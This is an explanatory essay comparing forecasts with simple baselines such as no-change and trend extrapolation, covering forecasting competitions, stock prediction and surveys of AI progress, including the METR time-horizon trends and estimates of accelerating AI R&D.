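Exchange rates could be a special case, since traders have strong incentives to remove any predictable pattern. Since 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has tested methods on a much wider range of data in a series of open contests called the M competitions. Entrants receive the past values of many quantities and forecast the next ones.

In the first three, simple methods and combinations of methods were about as accurate as sophisticated ones, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) recall in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. A typical simple method is exponential smoothing, which updates its forecast after each new value:

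New forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

If α is 1, this is the no-change forecast. A smaller α averages over more of the past, which helps when individual values are noisy.

Machine learning had mixed results in the fourth competition, M4, which used 100,000 series. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat a simple combination of statistical methods, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. Combinations took 12 of the top 17 places, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. But the winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, beat the simple combination by nearly 10%. Smyl (2020) describes the method in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*.

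Machine learning took the top places in the M5 competition, which ran from March to June 2020. Entrants forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales in 42,840 series, covering 3,049 products in ten stores as well as totals for departments, stores and states. These series moved together, unlike the mostly unrelated series of earlier competitions, and entrants also had data on prices, promotions and special events. Both conditions favour machine learning. A single product's history may be too short and noisy to train a complex model, but a model trained on thousands of products can learn patterns they share.

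Most entrants still lost to a simple method. The organisers' best benchmark applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts. Only 7.5% of teams beat it (Kolassa, 2021, *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*). The winning entry was more accurate than the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series.

The 7.5% probably understates what a careful team could achieve. Some entrants may have lost interest after a first attempt. Others had reason to gamble, because a wild forecast is more likely than a sensible one to reach the top ten, and finishing 50th is no better than finishing 500th. But Kolassa suspects that Walmart's sales suited simple methods unusually well. Walmart keeps its prices low and steady, whereas most retailers run frequent promotions that make sales jump.

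Kolassa also added benchmarks to a parallel contest, in which teams forecast ranges of sales instead of single numbers. The simplest assumed that future sales would be distributed like all past sales of the same product. It had an average error of 0.443, while four more sophisticated statistical models had errors between 0.798 and 1.872. Most of that gap came from large totals, such as a whole store's sales, which the sophisticated models were badly suited to forecast. For single products the gap was small, and Kolassa's benchmarks were competitive with the top 50 entries.

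### Stock prices and the missing baseline

Studies that don't test a simple rule can't show whether it beats their complex model. Sitaula and Opitz (2026) report in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* that studies using deep learning to predict stock prices often omit the no-change forecast, but they don't say how many do.

They then ran the comparison themselves on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They trained 24 neural network designs 30 times each to predict the next day's closing level, using past prices, market indicators and economic data. On 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025, the no-change forecast had a root mean square error of 53.16 index points. The best neural network design averaged 53.97, and the best of five linear regressions had an error of 54.63.

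Averaging the forecasts of ten networks reduced the error to 53.71, which was still higher than the no-change rule's error. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), so the networks may have been no worse than the rule, but nothing suggests that they were better. The networks were small and of older types, and the result doesn't rule out beating the rule with other models or more informative data.

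Any of these models could have looked impressive without a baseline. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.997 with the actual closing levels, but so did the no-change forecast, because the index moves little from one day to the next compared with how much it moves over four years. Two other common practices also make models look more accurate than they are. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that smoothing the prices used to test a model can cut its reported error by 10 to 20 points, and that reporting only the best of many training runs can cut it by 1 to 3 points. One of their own 180 runs of the simplest type of network scored 52.99, which would have seemed to beat the baseline if they had reported it alone.

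### Why simple rules are hard to beat, and when they fail

Simple rules do well when **change is slow**. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a stable long-run average, and r is the correlation between its value now and its value at the time being forecast. If its variance is 1, the expected squared error is 1 for the long-run average and 2(1 − r) for the no-change forecast. The best mix of the two predicts that a fraction r of the current departure from average will remain, and has an error of 1 − r²:

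| Correlation r | No-change | Long-run average | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.96 |

When r is 0.9, the no-change forecast removes 80% of the long-run average's error, so even a knowledgeable expert has little left to improve. The table also shows why the right baseline depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Today's weather is a good guide to the next few hours, but two weeks ahead the average for the time of year is better. In 1992, Murphy recommended the mix of the two as a baseline for weather forecasts.

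Noise favours simple rules because complex models have to estimate more from the data. Suppose an exchange rate has an upward trend of d per month, and its random monthly movements have a standard deviation of σ. The no-change forecast ignores the trend, which adds d² to its expected squared error. A forecaster who estimates the trend from n past months adds σ²/n instead, because the estimate is imprecise. Meese and Rogoff had 44 monthly changes available to fit their models for the first forecast. If σ is 3%, the trend must exceed about 0.45% a month, or more than 5% a year, before estimating it is better than ignoring it. Every further coefficient adds an error of this kind, so a simple rule can win even when the theory behind the complex model is true.

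When events are rare, a forecaster with real knowledge can still score worse than the base rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 country-years see a coup, and an analyst flags 20 as dangerous, 5 of which have coups. Coups are then 25 times as common among her picks as overall. If she gives those 20 cases a 50% chance and the rest 0.5%, her Brier score is 0.00997, slightly worse than the 0.0099 from forecasting 1% every time. If she had said 25% instead of 50%, she would have scored 0.0087, a skill score of 0.12 relative to the base rate.

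Weather forecasters face noise and rare events too, but they have made steady progress. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Their measure compares predicted and observed departures from the climate average, so predicting that July will be warmer than January does not raise a forecast's score.

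Meteorologists have advantages that political and economic forecasters lack. They know the physical equations that govern the atmosphere, have satellite measurements of its current state, and can check their forecasts every day. The weather also doesn't react to forecasts, as exchange rates do. If traders expect a currency to rise next month, they buy it now, and its price rises before the month begins. This may partly explain why a forecast of no change does so well in currency markets, although Rossi cautions that Meese and Rogoff's result doesn't prove that those markets are efficient.

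No-change forecasts and extrapolated trends miss turning points, and exponential smoothing adjusts only after they happen. If a shop's daily sales jump from 10 to 20 because of a promotion, and α is 0.3, the next three forecasts are 13, 15.1 and 16.6. A manager who knows about the promotion can do much better on the first day. Over a long period with few promotions, though, the rule could have the better average score.

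A fair test of forecasters has to choose its occasions before the outcomes are known, for example by taking every day on which a shop had announced a promotion, whether or not sales then jumped. Testing only on occasions when something did change favours anyone who always predicts change, because it leaves out all the false alarms.

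## Have forecasts of AI progress beaten simple rules?

Forecasts of AI progress have usually beaten the no-change forecast, which is easy to beat in a field that changes so fast. There is little evidence that they have beaten trend extrapolation. Results also depend on the forecaster and on what is being forecast. One group forecast the 2025 benchmark results well but greatly underestimated the same year's revenue.

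### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts between June and October, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Individually, they beat neither the no-change forecast nor the trend, and their median forecast didn't beat the trend either. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A member of the public who had extended every trend would therefore have done about as well as a typical expert or superforecaster, or better.

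These results pool AI with weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so they don't show how the rules did on AI alone. The forecasters did badly on AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
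|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

A no-change forecast would have done even worse, because it assumes no improvement. On the olympiad question, it would have had a Brier score of 1, compared with 0.95 for the group that forecast 2.3% and 0.84 for the group that forecast 8.6%. Both groups beat the rule, but their forecasts were still badly wrong.

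On climate technology, they made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, respectively, and the outcome was 0.01 million.

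The domain experts' lead on AI is therefore weaker evidence of insight than it looks. They expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The no-change forecast presumably did worse on AI and better on climate technology, but the pooled comparison doesn't show this.

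### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most heard about it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group tended to expect fast progress.

The research group Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes, but not with a simple rule's forecasts. That comparison is easy to make for the no-change forecast. The starting scores below include o3, a much stronger model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last two columns show errors in percentage points.

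| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
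| **Average** | | | | **10.1** | **30.3** |

The median forecast had a third of the no-change forecast's error, a skill score of 0.67. It also did well on a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems scored so that human experts get 1. The best AI score started at 0.61, the median forecast was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13, although the outcome covers only five of the seven problems.

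A stronger baseline would repeat the previous year's gain, but none of these benchmarks had existed for a full year. A rough version is possible for FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2% to 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release. Adding another 22 points gives a prediction of 46%, which was off by about 5 points, while the median forecast was off by less than 1.

Another simple rule, which needs no history, assumes that AI closes half the remaining gap to 100% each year. It would have missed by 12.8 points on average across the four benchmarks in the table, not much worse than the forecasters' 10.1. Without FrontierMath, it would have beaten them, missing by 9.9 points to their 13.2. But "half" was chosen with hindsight. A quarter would have seemed just as reasonable in advance, and the rule would then have missed by 16 points.

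Some of the forecasters' success on FrontierMath was luck. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Pooling the two groups partly cancelled their errors and gave an almost perfect median of 40%. The starting score is also doubtful, because OpenAI's own test of o3 gave 24% but Epoch AI later measured 18.7%. A no-change forecast of 18.7% would have missed by 22 points instead of 17.

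The forecasters gave reasons for some of their errors. On Cybench, some expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, since skill at these tasks suggests skill at real cyberattacks. On SWE-Bench Verified, they overestimated scores because they expected companies to train hard for a benchmark that featured in so many product announcements.

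Revenue was their biggest miss. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (current sales rate scaled to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

Many respondents reasoned that revenue had been doubling or tripling each year. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is $11.2 billion too low, while the median forecast was $14.4 billion too low. Tripling the outdated figure gives $14.1 billion, which is worse than the median forecast. The simple rule therefore beat the median forecast only when it used better data than the respondents did. Neither the rule nor the median forecast came close, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

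On public concern, the crowd's median forecast was less accurate than a forecast of no change. Forecasters in the survey predicted what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The no-change forecast was therefore off by about 0.2 percentage points, and the crowd's by about 1.4.

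Three yes-or-no questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time but much better than the score of 1 for a forecast of no change. With only three questions, one different outcome would have changed the score substantially.

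Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, these forecasters' roughly correct benchmark predictions put AI about on track to match humans at every cognitive task in 2030, their median date. Respondents who expected this after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference is small enough to be chance (p = 0.39), so accuracy about next year's benchmark scores gave no reason to prefer the earlier dates.

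### Earlier forecasts by researchers and by Metaculus

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or playing the video game Angry Birds at a high level. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers. By his count, the researchers had expected AI to reach 9 of the milestones by early 2023, and it had reached 10.

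The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But they don't appear to have done much better than the base rate. If 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, forecasting 31% for each one would also have scored about 0.21. That comparison is rough, partly because the researchers did not know the base rate in advance and partly because they had given the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, not a probability for 2023.

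Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold. Moving all their forecasts later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and moving them earlier by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. The writer Scott Alexander, looking at the same survey in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". These conclusions depend on some subjective decisions about whether AI had reached a milestone. Levermore's first calculation gave 0.19, and he revised it after changing his mind about two of those decisions.

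In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for a year of his own predictions about AI. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a topic was "hot". So some of his accuracy came from questions on which a simple rule could also have done well.

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the platform's own review, covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with numerical answers, and concludes that the community's forecasts about AI robustly beat naive baselines. The review disputes a claim that the community's Brier score on AI questions was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, because the 0.237 came from a small subset of those questions.

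Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, checked a separate Metaculus tournament on AI progress for bias by looking at where each outcome fell within the crowd's forecast range. If a crowd tends to underestimate progress, too many outcomes will fall near the top of the range. The outcomes were spread evenly enough that a statistical test found no evidence of bias in either direction, though such a test can miss a modest bias, especially with few questions.

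### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little earlier work had systematically mapped what these groups believe. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks.

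Most of the panel's questions concern 2026, 2030 or 2040, so few have final answers. But actual results have already passed some forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd (2026), a panel member who writes about AI, lists several in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
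| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panelists) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

On the programming test, the forecasters still beat the no-change forecast. When they answered, the four best models had each solved 1 of the 15 problems (7%). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved a third of the problems, a score the median expert had not expected before the end of 2030. The median forecast for 2026 therefore missed by at least 19 percentage points, and a no-change forecast would have missed by at least 26.

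One reader of that report objected that the jump was smaller than it seemed. The four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, each is worth almost 7 points, so one lucky solution visibly changes the score. Even so, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which is too large a gap to explain in this way.

Revenue forecasts can now be compared with a rule that repeats the previous year's growth. Tripling the $30.4 billion from the end of 2025 gives $91 billion, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. Repeating the 4.8-fold growth of 2025 instead gives about $144 billion for the end of 2026 and, if growth is steady, about $75 billion for July. The July figure was higher, at $100 billion. The starting figure includes xAI and the July figure doesn't, so this comparison slightly understates the gap.

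Respondents to both surveys forecast the best score on FrontierMath. Todd told the panel that it would be 32% at the end of 2026, and most other members expected less. The score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd made his forecast, the median forecast among AI Digest respondents was already higher, at 40% for the end of 2025.

### Do forecasters keep underestimating AI?

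In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) now calls AI "a forecasting anomaly". He argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, although their methods work well in other fields. His main example is the Millennium Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the motion of fluids.

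Earlier forecasts were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025.

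If OpenAI's solution counts as a success, the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. The forecast was still higher than the base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the list appeared, which works out to about a 4% chance of a solution each year. By summer less than half of the year remained, so the base rate was under 2%. Human mathematicians' record was a poor reference class for what AI could do in 2026.

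Todd finds the same pattern across many kinds of forecasts. He estimates that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know which would last. He also expected scores to rise by about the same number of points each year, but low scores often double.

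Some of the forecasting experts Alexander spoke to don't agree that there is a problem. One reason for doubt is that lists of misses are selective. If unbiased forecasters make 100 forecasts with 80% ranges, about 10 outcomes will land above the range and 10 below it. Anyone who lists only the outcomes above the range will make the forecasters look far too cautious.

Todd published his list in October 2026, which adds to the selection effect. A year-end forecast can prove too low as early as April, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. So most forecasts that are settled before their deadline will be underestimates. Three of the four forecasts in the table above are of this kind. Todd accepts that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

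One can also compile a list of overestimates. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, cites that forecast alongside Musk's newer claim that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. In the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, forecasts about 2025 were mostly too high. That list is selected too, since bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones.

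A more systematic example is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, so a year of predicted progress was taking about 16 months. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

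Tests whose organisers fixed the questions beforehand avoid most of this selection, and their results are mixed. The 2016 survey and the Metaculus tournament showed no clear bias. In the AI Digest survey, outcomes exceeded the median forecast on five of the six measures of progress (the benchmarks and revenue). If the measures were independent, unbiased forecasts would be too low on at least five of six about 11% of the time. Two of the five low forecasts were also nearly exact. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI outcomes in the table.

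Another reason for doubt is that questions about AI aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability, so one surprise about the pace of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities from 2022 gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, which would make the forecasts look very poor. But if all four depended on the same burst of progress, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities.

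A single surprise could explain why forecasts were too low in 2022, but it doesn't by itself explain why they were too low again in 2025. By then, forecasters had seen several years of fast progress and could have adjusted. The LEAP forecasts are therefore better evidence of a lasting bias than the tournament forecasts, at least for benchmarks and revenue. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything about AI. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

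Todd says his forecasts improved after he adjusted for the faster trend at the end of 2025. Forecasts that others made after that date will show whether they adjusted too. The next AI Digest survey closed on January 25, 2026, and covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion at the end of that year. LEAP asked for new forecasts in mid-2026, including near-term ones about the length of tasks that AI can complete (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

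## Which trend should a forecast of AI progress have to beat?

Two people can extend the same trend and get very different forecasts. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 60% in a year. A straight line adds 20 points every year, which gives 80% and then 100%. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens as it nears a ceiling, multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor every year. Those odds went from 40:60 to 60:40, a factor of 2.25, so the curve gives about 77% and then 88%. Other rules give other answers:

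| Rule | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Score grows by half each year | 90% | 135% |
| Score gains 20 points each year (straight line) | 80% | 100% |
| Odds grow 2.25-fold each year (logistic curve) | 77% | 88% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 90% | 75% | 83% |
| Errors fall by a third each year | 73% | 82% |

A ceiling of 90% would make sense if the answer key were wrong on a tenth of the questions. All five rules fit the two known scores perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one. A longer history would help, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Once a benchmark saturates, scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish one model from another.

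Suppose an expert had forecast 94% for the second year, and the score turned out to be 90%. She missed by 4 points, while the straight line missed by 10 and the logistic curve by 1.6. Her skill is 0.6 against the line and −1.5 against the curve, so anyone who picks the baseline after seeing the result can make her look good or bad. A researcher can do this unintentionally by fitting the trend to data that include the outcome.

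Writing down a rule for the baseline before the outcome is known prevents this. The rule has to specify the measure, the first date to include, the curve and its ceiling, and what happens if the benchmark's owners change the questions or rescore old models. If nobody wrote one down at the time, the next best option is to report the results for several plausible rules, including those that weaken the conclusion.

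The rule must also specify whose scores to follow. The record score on a leaderboard can rise just because more systems are tested. If the true scores of 20 systems are each two standard errors below a target, and their measurement errors are independent, the chance that at least one measured score reaches the target is 37%, compared with 2% for a single system. Following one company's models avoids much of this problem but misses any progress made elsewhere.

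Totals can also mislead because their growth can speed up when no component's growth does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If a company with $20 billion in revenue keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and one with $9 billion keeps growing tenfold, their total grows 5.5-fold in the first year and 7.2-fold in the second. Extending each company's trend separately would have predicted the total's faster growth.

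No measure of AI capability is neutral, either. One more degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. A trend can therefore be straight on one measure and curved on another, even if both track the same underlying progress.

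### When would AI match superforecasters?

In 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver said on a podcast that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two years. That October, Bastani and colleagues compared both predictions with their straight-line forecast that AI would match top human forecasters in November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028).

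Even this simple rule gave different dates depending on which questions it was applied to. Separate lines reached parity in June 2026 for questions generated from datasets and in March 2026 for questions taken from prediction markets. ForecastBench weights the two kinds equally, so a system that followed both lines would have caught up overall by June at the latest, not in November. The discrepancy probably arose because the two lines followed different record-holders. OpenAI's o3 led on dataset questions, while GPT-4.5 led on market questions, largely by copying the prices in its prompt.

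The projected date also depended on how the line was drawn. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had 0.101. A line through those two scores alone reaches the superforecasters' 0.081 in about May 2026, six months earlier than the published line.

Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds repeated the exercise with newer systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They again got November 2026, with a slightly narrower interval of January 2026 to November 2027. Their date for market questions moved later, from March to August.

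Human forecasters expected a longer wait. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, partly because so many AI systems are tested that one could reach it by chance. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

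The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the line's central date and well within its interval. Cowen's prediction was slightly too late, while Silver's earliest date was about nine years away. LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, not when it would match them, so the panel's dates may still be right. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the parity claim, because the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in 2024.

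The straight line from October did well, but it was based on models with simple prompts and no access to news. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes the systems that reached parity as agents, which can use tools such as web search. Models with simple prompts might have taken longer. The forecast interval was also easy to hit because it spanned more than two years, so this one success is only weak evidence that straight lines are the right baseline for AI.

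### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human would need for it. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The system itself usually works for much less time than its time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an estimate. It then runs each AI system on the tasks, typically six times each, and fits this curve to the results:

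Log-odds of success = β × (log of time horizon − log of task length)

When a task is as long as the horizon, the log-odds of success are zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The coefficient β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. The long-run figure barely changed, but growth was much faster in more recent windows. The last column of the table shows what Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be after a year at each rate, starting from 5.3 hours, the longest at the time.

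| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

All three are exponential trends in the same series, yet the longest forecast is almost five times the shortest.

The trend also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the revised ones. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Someone who had fixed a baseline in 2025 would have had to choose which set of figures to score it against.

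The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the human times. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human times. A plausible systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

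A constant doubling time does not imply constant progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI had been improving steadily, its horizon should have grown more slowly after passing 30 minutes.

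The time horizon of the best AI systems grew faster than the seven-month trend. It was about an hour in early 2025, so doubling every seven months would have brought it to a little over three hours by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was above the trend. Doubling every four months would have given eight hours, and METR had already suspected in 2025 that growth had sped up in 2024.

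In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she added a few in case the faster recent growth was real. By March, she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. Her January forecast improved on the long-run trend, but extending the trend since 2024 would have brought her much closer to her later guess.

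Nobody can check these year-end forecasts precisely, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the January task set unreliable. An update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

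The trend is also a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an extrapolation that put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, at 80% reliability. He compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of this gap is expected because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most real work is messier. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. A forecast of AI's usefulness at work should therefore have to beat a trend in workplace data, not METR's.

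### Breaks in the trend

The clearest evidence of a recent break in the trend comes from a single company. After its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone extending the old trend in October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the next year's improvement.

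The figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and it depends on several of the choices described above. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

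METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

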